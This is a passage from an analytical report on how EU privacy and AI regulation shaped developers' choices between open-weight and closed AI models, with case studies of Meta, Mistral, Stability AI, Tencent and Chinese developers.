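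The extra cost to EU firms in these industries is about €18 billion a year, excluding one-off compliance costs and any effect on innovation. Larger firms had smaller percentage increases in the cost of data, which is consistent with compliance being partly a fixed cost. Demirer and colleagues also cite surveys in which compliance cost small and medium-sized businesses about $1.7 million and large ones about $70 million. At those figures, compliance takes a smaller share of a large firm's revenue if that revenue is more than about 41 times the smaller firm's.

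### Foreign sites that blocked Europeans

Some non-EU websites, including those of the Chicago Tribune and the Los Angeles Times, avoided GDPR by refusing visitors from the EU. Another researcher had listed 1,361 such sites, but Johnson and colleagues found only 13 of them in their sample. They found 29 more by searching manually, for a total of 42 sites, or 0.15% of the sample.

This percentage probably understates how common blocking was, because the sample consisted mostly of sites popular in Europe, which had the most to lose from blocking European visitors. A local American newspaper with few European readers would have had more reason to block them, but was less likely to be in the sample.

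Many foreign sites instead stayed available and became more careful. Sites with a small share of EU visitors cut about twice as many vendors in the first week as sites with mostly EU visitors. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the fines depend on worldwide revenue. A fine of 4% of worldwide revenue would equal 80% of annual EU revenue for a company that earns 5% of its revenue in the EU, but 5% for a company that earns 80% there.

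The AI Act's 3% limit creates a similar incentive. If an AI developer earns 5% of its revenue in the EU, a maximum fine would take 60% of its annual EU revenue. The developer could respond by complying more carefully or by staying out of the EU, and GDPR led to both responses.

### Companies that sold compliance

GDPR also created business for companies that help others comply. Consent-management companies supply the pop-ups that ask website visitors to accept tracking, and record the answers. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) found fewer than 20 of these companies before GDPR. The early leader, Iubenda, supplied over 40% of the websites that used such a service, most of them Italian. New competitors, including OneTrust and Cookiebot, quickly reduced its lead. OneTrust is now the largest worldwide, with a share of about 28%.

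Several companies now compete for this business, even though the table above shows a 56.5% rise in concentration among privacy-compliance vendors. That figure leaves out companies that entered the market later, because Johnson and colleagues classified vendors before GDPR. It also covers a tiny group, with about 0.02 vendors per site before the deadline. The later study is a better guide to how the market developed.

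Websites could buy a compliance service and still not comply with GDPR. Johnson and colleagues found that the share of sites using a consent or cookie-notice tool rose from 9.5% to 17.1% during 2018. But many of these sites still loaded outside vendors before visitors had consented, which the Irish and Dutch regulators said was illegal. Many of the pop-ups also made it easier to accept tracking than to refuse it.

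### How far the comparison with AI goes

Fixed compliance costs weigh most on small companies, and this is probably as true of AI regulation as it was of GDPR. Jiménez Hernández points out that GDPR had no minimum company size. The AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models don't have one either.

Business customers' caution may favor large vendors less under the AI Act than it did under GDPR. Peukert and colleagues explain that a website could be jointly responsible for its vendor's privacy violations, so it had a legal reason to choose a large vendor that seemed able to comply. Under the AI Act, a company that uses a model through an API isn't responsible if the developer fails to test the model. Customers that build high-risk systems may become more cautious from December 2027, when their own safety duties begin.

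Privacy law could favour open weights. GDPR burdens the sharing of data with third parties more than a company's own use of it, according to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025). This helped Google, which offers many services within one company. But a business that runs an open-weight model on its own servers doesn't have to send personal data to an AI developer, whereas an API customer often does. Some companies might therefore run their own models out of the same legal caution that led websites to keep using Google's services.

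Other differences make it risky to apply the 17% figure to AI. GDPR covered over 20 million firms, while the Code of Practice's chairs expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to only 5 to 15 providers. With so few companies, one developer's decision could change market concentration more than the average response to the law. GDPR also had no exemption for companies that gave their product away in an open form. The AI Act has one, which could partly offset the advantage of size for less capable models, but the GDPR studies don't show by how much.

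Web tools also can't be copied as freely as published weights. When a website removes a vendor's code, the vendor stops receiving data from that site, but people can keep running an open-weight model after its developer leaves the market. Revenue-based measures of concentration would miss most of this use, and the developer's exit would barely change them if it had earned nothing from its weights.

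The timing of websites' response to GDPR is a more useful lesson. Websites made most of their vendor cuts within days of the deadline, then added vendors while regulators issued no fines. AI developers' behavior before the Commission could fine them may likewise be a poor guide to their behavior under active enforcement. Early reactions to the new powers might also fade if the Commission rarely uses them.

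Of the three suspected shifts in AI release, GDPR is most informative about the move to hosts. Under GDPR, customers favoured large suppliers, and a new industry sold compliance as a service. AI hosts could plausibly attract business both as large suppliers and as sellers of compliance. But companies that sold consent tools usually left the website responsible for using them properly, so their growth doesn't show that a host would take on a developer's legal duties.

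GDPR also somewhat supports the withholding hypothesis, because it shows that foreign companies with few European customers may cut them off. It can't show how many AI developers would do the same. A website can block European visitors at any time, but a developer that has published its weights must rely mainly on the licence to keep Europeans from using them.

These studies mostly can't test the closure hypothesis. The vendors already ran their tools on their own servers, so they weren't choosing between selling access and publishing something for others to run. The website studies would also have missed customers shifting the other way, because a site that replaced a vendor with software on its own server would appear only to have dropped the vendor. Demirer and colleagues come closest to testing for such a shift. To check whether firms had moved data from the cloud to their own machines,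 they looked separately at start-ups, which tend to use only the cloud. The results were similar, so GDPR doesn't seem to have caused a large move to self-run computing.

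## Has compliance pushed developers toward closed products?

Compliance has probably not pushed developers toward closed products, at least among the large developers whose decisions are public. Meta closed its best models in April 2026, but business reasons explain that better than the AI Act does, and Meta began publishing weights again eight days after the Commission gained the power to fine it. Stability AI cited the AI Act when it withdrew two image models, but the models were old and the company also gave another reason. Smaller developers are harder to judge because there is little evidence about models that were never released.

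### Meta's move from Llama to Muse

Meta published the weights of its Llama models for several years and was the leading American supporter of open release, but it launched Muse Spark as a closed model on April 8, 2026. The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026) describes a nine-month rebuild by a new unit under Alexandr Wang, who joined when Meta spent $14.3 billion on a stake in his company, Scale AI. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote on launch day that the Muse family would include new open models.

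Since then, Meta has opened some Muse models and kept others closed.

| Model | First offered | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed; runs Meta's own assistant |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | Closed; API in a limited preview |
| Muse Glimmer (30 billion parameters) | August 2026 | Open weights under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | API only at first; open weights since October 15 as Muse Spark Open, with some commercial restrictions |
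| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | Closed at launch; Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Closed |

Closing Muse Spark didn't exempt Meta from any AI Act duties, since only open models can qualify for the exemption. Meta still placed the model on the EU market on April 8, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a document that Article 53 requires. Meta's API terms from July name its Irish subsidiary as the contracting party for European customers, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in such terms.

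Closing its models could have spared Meta the cost of worst-case testing and the legal risk from copies it can't recall. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports Wang as saying that security and performance are the reasons Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology. "Security" could loosely include the legal risk, but Wang's reported remarks don't mention regulation.

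Kitson presents Muse Spark Open as a way to benefit from the AI Act's exemption, but the model's licence makes this doubtful. Meta describes "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, which implies that some can't. Such a restriction would disqualify the model from the exemption. Llama's licence had a similar problem, since companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission.

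Glimmer is a better candidate for the exemption. Its licence has no commercial restrictions, as Amanda Brock, head of the industry group OpenUK, notes in *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026). Meta made Glimmer by distilling a larger Muse model, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The AI Act's rules could encourage this split, with a large model behind an API and a small distilled one with open weights. But Meta then published the weights of the much larger Spark 1.2 under a licence that probably doesn't qualify for the exemption, so the exemption can't be its main reason for opening models.

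### What else could explain Meta's decision

Revenue is the most convincing alternative explanation. *Life After Llama* interprets Meta's closed release as an attempt to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. Meta had already tried to earn money from Llama. According to News Minimalist's *Meta engages in revenue-sharing for Llama AI models*, a court filing revealed that Meta received a share of the revenue of companies that hosted the models, although Zuckerberg had said selling access wasn't its business model. Selling access to a closed model brings in more, because customers can't buy it anywhere else.

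An API can also supply training data. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* describes a cheap tier in which Meta may train future models on customers' prompts and the model's answers. The discounts imply the following prices:

| Price per million tokens | Standard tier | Tier that allows training |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $1.25 | $0.10 |
| Output | $4.25 | $0.20 |

A customer who sends and receives a million tokens pays $5.50 on the standard tier and $0.30 on the tier that lets Meta use their data. Meta gives up $5.20 in revenue, so it evidently thinks the data is worth having, though the low price may also be meant to attract new customers. Meta gets no such data from open weights. Its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that it can't see what people send to copies of Llama on other companies' servers.

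Commercial reasons also explain why Meta started publishing weights again. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* suggests that Meta first closed its models to chase OpenAI and Anthropic, then changed course as the cost of running AI rose and businesses wanted more control over their models. This is one analyst firm's interpretation, but compliance explains the reopening less well, because Meta's legal duties hadn't become lighter.

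The cost of training gives developers a reason to charge for a model, but it doesn't predict which models they will keep closed. Meta had already paid to train Spark 1.2 when it published the weights. Chinese developers and Mistral also give away models that were expensive to train.

Fear of copying seems a weak explanation in Meta's case. A competitor can distil a closed model by collecting its answers through the API, so withholding the weights protects it only partly. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 banned using the models' output to train other models, but from Llama 3.1 onwards Meta allowed it as long as the new model's name began with "Llama". Wang expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and, according to Kitson, regards foreign adoption as a good outcome.

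Misuse risk probably has some influence. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because it was publishing the weights, and checked the model against the release thresholds in its risk framework. But it is hard to tell how much safety explains the decision to keep Muse Wonder closed, especially since Zuckerberg has suggested that competitors keeping their most powerful models secret could be dangerous.

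Meta now sells its best model and publishes, at most, a weaker one, much as other American laboratories did before the AI Act existed. When Meta released the weights of Spark 1.2, it had already launched Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. OpenAI's gpt-oss was likewise weaker than its closed o3. The economic models predict this pattern even without a safety law.

The closure hypothesis predicts the same pattern because, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, the exemption doesn't cover frontier models. The age of the pattern is the best reason to doubt that the Act caused it. The Act may still reinforce it, but we can't tell from Meta's releases by how much.

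### Meta's refusal to sign the Code

In July 2025, about two weeks before the duties for general-purpose models took effect, Meta announced that it would not sign the Code of Practice. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties for model developers" and of measures that went beyond the AI Act, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. He predicted that the rules would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe".

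The refusal shows that Meta objected to the expected cost or risk of compliance, but not that the cost influenced how Meta released its models. A company that refuses the voluntary Code still has every duty in the Act, and closing its models doesn't remove those duties. Kaplan's prediction was about whether frontier models would reach Europe at all, and Meta's next major model was on the EU market the day it launched.

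Meta denied EU companies the rights to some Llama models that process images, but it still licensed the open weights elsewhere.

### Mistral's three-week delay

Mistral, a French developer, offered its largest model, Mistral Large 4, through an API on October 6, 2026, just after enforcement began, and published the weights on October 29. Someone looking only at the three weeks in between might have concluded that Mistral had given up on open weights.

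But Mistral had planned from the start to open the API first and release the weights later. When the API opened, *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the weights would follow on October 27. The delay can't have been a way to postpone legal duties either, because they applied from the first day of the API preview.

Mistral used the time to improve the model. Extra training using customers' feedback raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, from 28% to 41%, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mistral also reports that the model's refusal rate for harmful cybersecurity requests rose from about 95% to 97%. A developer has a good reason to make such improvements before an irreversible release, regardless of what the law requires.

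Compliance could still encourage such previews, because a developer that has to assess systemic risk would learn something from a few weeks of real use. If more developers use them, the law might delay open releases by a few weeks without preventing them.

Mistral also has more to gain from openness than Meta does. It sells "sovereign AI" to governments and companies that want to run and control their own models, so closing Large 4 would remove part of what its customers pay for. Mistral's continued release of weights therefore shows that a developer can bear the AI Act's costs when openness is central to its business, but it is weaker evidence about developers that earn nothing from their weights.

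### Stability AI's withdrawal of old image models

Stability AI has made the clearest public statement linking the AI Act to the removal of open weights. The company withdrew its image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 from Hugging Face, saying it wanted to tidy up its range of models and "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements for the EU AI Act in 2026". Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, found the statement in a discussion on the site.

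It is unclear which requirements Stability AI meant. Both models date from 2022, so the deadline for any general-purpose model duties would be August 2027, not 2026. The statement could refer to the Act's separate rule that AI-generated images must carry a machine-readable mark, which took effect on December 2, 2026 for generative systems already on the market in early August 2026. The company may also have preferred to retire old models rather than pay for legal advice on which rules applied.

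Compliance may have contributed to Stability AI's withdrawal of the models, though it's impossible to say whether the company would have kept them without the AI Act. Even a small cost can lead a developer to withdraw a model that earns nothing and has better successors.

The withdrawal is still poor evidence that compliance pushes developers toward closed products, because Stability AI was retiring the models rather than moving them behind an API. It also had a limited effect on who could use the models, since other users had uploaded copies to Hugging Face that people could download instead. Anyone who relied on the official page did lose the developer's documentation and a place to report problems.

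### Developers that published weights under the same rules

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction to Meta. On August 5, 2025, three days after the AI Act's model duties took effect, it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI used the Apache 2.0 licence, which should satisfy the exemption's licensing condition, and signed the Code of Practice.

Two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, also under Apache 2.0, and published its training data and code. In a statement that a user quoted on Hugging Face, its developers say they built it with "due consideration" to Swiss data protection law and the AI Act's transparency obligations, which is more cautious than claiming full compliance. Because Apertus is publicly funded, its developers had no API revenue to give up.

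Both models were subject to relatively light duties. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb (6 × parameters × tokens) puts its training compute at about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. The larger gpt-oss model uses only about 5 billion parameters for each token, so it is probably below the threshold too. These releases show that the lighter duties don't prevent open publication, but few people would have expected them to.

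Larger open models are a better test. Mistral Large 4 uses 52 billion parameters per token and would cross the systemic-risk threshold after training on about 32 trillion tokens. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion and would cross it after about 40 trillion. Alibaba used about 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025, so one or both of these models may well be subject to the full systemic-risk duties. If both are, Meta and Mistral published weights despite facing the heaviest obligations in the Act.

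Mistral had also prepared documentation for an earlier open model, Mistral Large 3, which it released under Apache 2.0 in December 2025 (Mistral, 2025). The company's legal site lists it as a general-purpose AI model and offers a documentation package to download. A company that sells to governments and large businesses probably needs such documents for its customers anyway, which reduces the added cost of the law.

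Amazon, which developed Ergo, is another developer that has signed the Code and publishes weights. It can earn money when customers run models on its cloud, so it has less reason than most developers to worry about lost API sales.

### Comparing decisions with legal deadlines

The dates when developers became more closed don't fit well with fear of fines as the main cause. If it were, the shift should have come around August 2026.

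| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Meta refuses to sign the Code |
| August 2, 2025 | **The AI Act's model duties take effect, without fines** |
| August 5, 2025 | OpenAI publishes gpt-oss |
| December 2, 2025 | Mistral publishes Large 3 |
| April 8, 2026 | Meta launches Muse Spark as a closed model |
| August 2, 2026 | **The Commission can investigate and fine providers** |
| August 10, 2026 | Meta publishes Muse Glimmer |
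| October 15, 2026 | Meta publishes Muse Spark Open |
| October 29, 2026 | Mistral publishes Large 4 |

Release dates are an imperfect guide to when companies make decisions. Meta's nine-month rebuild must have begun around July 2025, when the duties were about to take effect and Meta was rejecting the Code. Its lawyers could have argued for closed models then. But Meta would have had the same reason to keep Spark 1.2 closed in October 2026, when the risk of a fine was more immediate. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) makes clear that this was the same model Meta had been selling through its API, so Meta gave up exclusive control of an existing product.

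There is also no good comparison group to show what would have happened without the Act. It covers foreign developers too, so few similar companies fall outside it.

### What developers write about the AI Act

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues looked beyond these few companies by searching Hugging Face for explicit mentions of the AI Act. They searched over 4.2 million descriptions of models, datasets and applications, along with discussions and records of changes. The search covered projects created up to September 2, 2026, a month after enforcement began. Two researchers then read and classified the matches.

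Only 1,394 descriptions, or about one in 3,000, mentioned the Act. Of the 1,012 that belonged to models, 955 contained a statement about compliance or who was responsible for it, often just a sentence or two long. Some developers claimed to comply, while others said European users were responsible for compliance. In nine descriptions, developers argued that the Act didn't apply.

The number is low partly because many of the site's three million models are small or are modified copies of other models, so their developers don't have the duties of general-purpose model providers. Some other developers may be relying on the open-source exemption without qualifying for it. A model can't be exempt without a suitable licence, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 37.8% of models on Hugging Face declared a licence in machine-readable form.

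If compliance were already a major worry for people who publish weights, more of them would probably mention it. But the study looked only for public mentions of the law, and companies often handle legal questions privately. It did not ask developers why they chose a form of release. Its data also leaves out models that their owners deleted or made private before the researchers collected them, and models that developers chose not to upload. A small company that read the Act and chose to sell API access instead would not appear in the data.

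## Do developers withhold open weights from regulated markets?

Some developers have withheld open weights from the EU, but the practice was declining by the time the Commission could impose fines. Meta did not license its Llama models that process images to European developers. Tencent, a Chinese technology group, excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea from the licences for its Hunyuan models. Both companies introduced these restrictions before the AI Act's duties for models applied, and both released new models without a territorial exclusion in mid-2026.

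A developer that wants to publish weights can respond to EU law by excluding the EU in the licence, complying with the law, or publishing worldwide with no visible sign of compliance. In the last case, outsiders often can't tell whether the developer is breaking the law, relying on an exemption or complying without advertising it.

### The Llama and Hunyuan exclusions

In July 2024, Meta said it would soon launch a multimodal Llama model, which handles images as well as text, but not in the EU. A spokesperson blamed an "unpredictable" regulatory environment, according to heise online's *Meta*. Llama 3.2 followed in September. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* quotes its terms, which withhold rights to the multimodal versions from people domiciled in the EU and from companies with their principal place of business there. The small text-only versions stayed available in the EU.

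Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) contains the same clause. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released in April 2025 process images, so European developers got no rights to either. The clause doesn't apply to end users of a product that contains the model. An American company could therefore build a photo-search app on Llama 4 and offer it in Germany, but a German company couldn't build the same app.

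Tencent's exclusion goes further. Tencent's (2025) licence for HunyuanImage 3.0, an image generator, bars anyone from using the model in the EU, the UK or South Korea, even through an API, and from using or displaying its output there. Read literally, the licence would stop an American designer from showing a client in Paris a picture made with the model. Elsewhere in the licence, Tencent claims no rights in the output, so it is unclear how it would enforce the restriction on output.

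| Model or event | Date | Who has no licence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, multimodal versions | September 2024 | People and companies based in the EU |
| HunyuanVideo | December 2024 | Anyone in the EU, the UK or South Korea |
| Hunyuan 3D 2.0 | January 2025 | Anyone in the EU, the UK or South Korea |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | People and companies based in the EU |
| **The AI Act's model duties take effect** | August 2025 | |
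| HunyuanImage 3.0 | September 2025 | Anyone in the EU, the UK or South Korea |
| Hy3 preview (Tencent) | April 2026 | Anyone in the EU, the UK or South Korea |
| Hy3 (Tencent) | July 2026 | Nobody |
| **The Commission can fine providers** | August 2026 | |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | August 2026 | Nobody |

### Was the AI Act the reason?

The early dates don't rule out the AI Act as a motive, since companies often prepare for a law before it applies. But Llama 3.2 would have had until August 2027 to comply, almost three years after its release.

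Meta had other legal problems in the EU in 2024. It had changed its terms of use to let it train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts, including photos, and gave Europeans only a chance to object. Data protection experts argued that this broke EU law, and Meta suspended the plan there. According to heise online, it was not entirely clear whether Meta withheld the multimodal model because of the AI Act, the GDPR or the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large platforms.

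The AI Act poorly explains why Meta withheld only the multimodal versions, because the Act's duties for model developers don't distinguish between text and images. A dispute about photos explains it slightly better, although that dispute also concerned written posts.

Meta was also keeping most of its own AI applications out of the EU at the time, and Apple was holding back its Apple Intelligence features, citing the Digital Markets Act. The difficulty evidently affected integrated products as well as open weights.

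The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama-4 models, leaves EU out in the cold* reports that by 2025 Meta was citing "regulatory uncertainties" around the AI Act as its reason for excluding the EU from Llama 4. The Act's duties for AI models would take effect four months later. Meta was also pressing EU policymakers for clearer or lighter rules, so it had a reason to emphasise the Act's costs. The different motives may overlap, because a company already in a dispute over its training data might worry about how opponents could use the training-data summary the Act requires.

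The AI Act explains Tencent's choice of territories even less well. Tencent's licence excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea without giving a reason. The UK has no equivalent law, and South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect more than a year after Tencent excluded the country. All three territories have strict privacy laws, but so do many places that Tencent did not exclude.

Tencent may have reused a standard text. The licence for HunyuanImage 3.0 mistakenly names the previous version, 2.1, in its definition of the software, and its attached acceptable use policy dates from November 2024. Tencent (2025) applied the same exclusion to Hunyuan 3D 2.0, a model that generates 3D objects. That model would probably fall outside the AI Act's model duties, which under the Commission's guidelines generally apply to models that generate text, speech, images or video. But the guidelines came out six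 months after the model, so Tencent's lawyers couldn't have relied on them.

A blanket exclusion takes a few lines in the licence and saves the developer from paying lawyers to work out which foreign laws apply to each model. This kind of compliance cost may well have motivated Tencent, even if the AI Act's specific duties did not.

### Dropping the exclusion in 2026

In April 2026, Tencent published a preview of its Hy3 language model under its own community licence. The licence still excluded the three territories, according to *Hy3*, a page about the model by the vendor Opper. In July, Tencent released the full version under Apache 2.0, which grants rights worldwide. An EU user on Hugging Face thanked Tencent for listening to feedback and "removing the EU license blocks".

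Tencent dropped the exclusion only weeks before the Commission gained the power to fine providers, so fear of fines was probably not the main reason for having it. Tencent more likely dropped it to attract foreign customers. On August 5, Tencent (2026) announced broader international access to Hy3 across its products and cloud services.

The AI Act's open-source exemption may have lowered the compliance cost of this change. Hy3 uses 21 billion parameters per token. By the usual rule of thumb for training compute, it would cross the Act's systemic-risk threshold only after training on about 79 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3. If Hy3 is below the threshold, the Apache licence should help it qualify for the exemption. The HunyuanImage licence would not have qualified even without its territorial exclusion, because it required companies with more than 100 million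 monthly users to get Tencent's permission.

The licences for Meta's Muse Glimmer, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 don't exclude any territory either. But older exclusions remain. One commenter on Hy3's page pointed to an earlier Tencent model, HY-MT1.5-7B, whose licence still rules out use in the EU.

### Do exclusions stop downloads?

Hugging Face lets developers block downloads from the EU, and Meta did this for the multimodal versions of Llama 3.2. In *Request for Compliance with EU Regulations*, the user molbal complained about the block and asked Meta to give Europeans access. Tencent's page for Hunyuan3D-2 has a similar block, which required adding one line to the page's settings.

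These download blocks don't match the licences. Meta's licence depends on where a person or company is based, but its block depends on where the download takes place. An American visiting Paris couldn't download Llama 3.2's multimodal versions despite having the right to use them. A company based in Paris has no such right but could download them through a server in Virginia. The setting on Tencent's page mentions only the EU, so it presumably doesn't stop users in the UK or South Korea, which the licence also excludes.

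Once someone outside the EU has the file, only the licence discourages them from passing it on. There are no reliable figures for how many Europeans use the excluded models. People who read licences and worry about them are the most likely to obey. In the forum thread *Hunyuan License?*, an EU resident called Arunderan asked whether they could use HunyuanVideo at all, or post the results on YouTube. They had heard a rumour that a well-known video maker had taken down a video because of the licence.

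Companies with legal departments would probably avoid an excluded model, especially because a business that brings one to the EU market may become its provider. An exclusion can therefore keep a model out of commercial products in Europe while doing little to stop hobbyists or criminals from using it.

### Publishing worldwide without mentioning the law

Most people who publish models don't mention the AI Act. In their Hugging Face study, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found relevant mentions in 0.033% of descriptions, 0.004% of discussions and 0.0002% of the messages that accompany changes to a project.

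The researchers searched for "AI Act", "Artificial Intelligence Act", the law's official number and the abbreviation "AIA". The abbreviation produced 1,400 false matches, many of them from projects about Arosi, a language whose international code is "aia". Two researchers independently classified the 3,332 matches and agreed on 96% of them. They settled the rest by discussion, and left out false matches and texts that weren't in English.

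| What the text does | Descriptions | Discussions | Change messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a statement about compliance or who is responsible for it | 1,129 | 16 | 63 |
| Helps people learn about the Act | 137 | 7 | 34 |
| Offers a tool for compliance | 116 | 3 | 35 |
| Argues that the Act doesn't apply | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports an alleged violation | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 1,394 | 41 | 132 |

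The statements about compliance contain little detail about how anyone meets the duties. Among those who denied that the Act applied, one owner argued that a model wasn't general-purpose because its training used less than 10^23 operations. The owner attributed that threshold to the Act, but it comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

Users rarely hold developers to account either. One person opened 10 of the 15 discussions that alleged a violation, and other users reported that person as a spammer in three of them.

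A developer that doesn't mention the AI Act may still be complying with it. It could publish a training summary or a copyright policy without naming the Act, or keep its documents on another website, as Mistral does. A developer could also claim compliance without having done the work. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues point out that projects commonly report on GDPR compliance, which makes the silence about the AI Act striking, but they can't tell whether developers are unaware of the duties, consider them unimportant or don't know how to document compliance.

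The study also leaves out gated models, which users can download only after accepting extra conditions. The researchers suggest that some developers may use gating to comply with the Act. Hugging Face's EU block is one of its gating settings, so the study probably misses many of the models withheld from the EU. It is therefore better evidence about developers who publish without gating than about how often developers exclude the EU.

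### Chinese developers and the AI Act

No Chinese model developer had signed the Code of Practice by September 2026. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including several that publish weights, such as Mistral, Amazon and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

The list doesn't show which developers have published training summaries. Meta, for example, published one for Muse Spark without signing the Code. It is unclear how many Chinese developers have published them. ComplexDiscovery advises organisations that use open models in Europe to check for the summary and the copyright policy themselves.

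Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that Chinese model developers have also not signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which has about 190 signatories. The European Commission lists the Chinese computer maker Lenovo as a signatory, but only to the part of the code for companies that use AI systems rather than develop them.

A Huxiu commentary argues that Chinese developers face risks whether or not they sign EU codes. If they sign and promote their weights in Europe, they might provoke their own government into restricting exports of advanced models, and China has since proposed such restrictions. If they don't sign, they can expect EU regulators to examine them case by case. This is a plausible reason for caution, but the commentary doesn't cite any developer who has given it.

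### Why companies use Chinese models anyway

The main attraction of Chinese open-weight models is price. Huxiu reports that the AI company Lindy cut the cost of running its models by about 95% when it switched from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek-V4, and that the Estonian company Floxy saved about 92% by moving to DeepSeek-V3. Companies can also run the models on their own servers and keep their data in Europe. Siemens is adding Alibaba's Qwen to its software for managing industrial products.

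American companies have similar reasons for using Chinese open-weight models. An investigation by two US House committees found that businesses choose them because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the US to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

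Both companies told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. If European companies also pay nothing, a Chinese developer would lose little direct income by excluding the EU, and should do so if it expects compliance to be expensive. Most leading Chinese developers haven't excluded the EU, so they probably expect to spend little. They may have already done much of the work, or they may doubt that the Commission will pursue a company with few assets in Europe. Alternatively, they might value European users for other benefits, such as reputation or future sales.

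### The June 2026 restriction

In June 2026, the Trump administration placed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, and Fable 5 briefly went offline worldwide. The government later withdrew the controls. According to the Financial Times, as cited by Huxiu, the episode deeply affected how European companies think about foreign suppliers by reminding them that they could lose access to important technology overnight. At that month's G7 summit, French president Emmanuel Macron warned Donald Trump and the heads of AI companies that such a shutdown would hurt the companies as well as their European customers.

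Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the think tank Bruegel, wrote in August that Chinese open models had become more attractive to Europe than ever, but warned that Europe can't depend on them.

These accounts describe attitudes and don't measure how much European use of Chinese models grew after June. Lower prices would have attracted customers anyway. But the restriction exposed a weakness of API access unrelated to compliance costs. A government can order an American company to stop serving Europeans, but it can't disable a model they have already downloaded. Greater demand for downloadable models also gives developers more to lose by excluding the EU.

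### Two views of dependence

On July 24, 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other organisations published a letter asking the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. ComplexDiscovery reports that the number of signatories grew from 25 to 77 within days and came to include OpenAI and Google. The signatories argue that open weights strengthen competition and keep customers from being locked into a single provider.

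Many signatories would benefit commercially. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models, and Meta and Mistral publish weights. Two days earlier, nearly 200 start-ups had made the more specific request that the government not ban Chinese open-weight models. They argued that a ban would raise their costs and entrench a few dominant American providers.

Anthropic did not sign the July letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never sought a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". But he disputed the claim that openness reliably helps defenders more than attackers, and called for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

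The Republican chairs of the two House committees are much more critical of the Chinese models. Their November report, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), describes free weights as a deliberate Chinese strategy to create dependence. The House Homeland Security Committee compares the models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. The committee also notes that new licences already require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

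The comparison with Huawei probably overstates the time and money needed to switch models. The chairs warn that removing the models could take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). But DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system. If China stopped exporting new models, companies could keep using the ones they had downloaded while they looked for alternatives. They would, however, lose access to improvements, which matters more the faster the models advance.

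The committees have a stronger case when they argue that Chinese models are hard to trace. Anyone can modify and rename an open model and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. Users may also pay the developer nothing, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely companies use the models.

The chairs call for a national effort to develop open-weight American models that companies can download and adapt, which many of the July signatories would welcome. The harder disagreement is over whether companies should use Chinese models until American ones can match their price and performance.

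## Do hosting companies take over the compliance work?

Hosting companies take over some of the monitoring, but developers usually keep their legal duties for a model under the AI Act. Another company takes on those duties only in unusual cases, and it may lack the training records needed to comply. Amazon's cloud, AWS, stores more data to detect abuse of some closed models than of open ones, and it makes customers responsible for the content they generate with either kind.

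### What a host can take on

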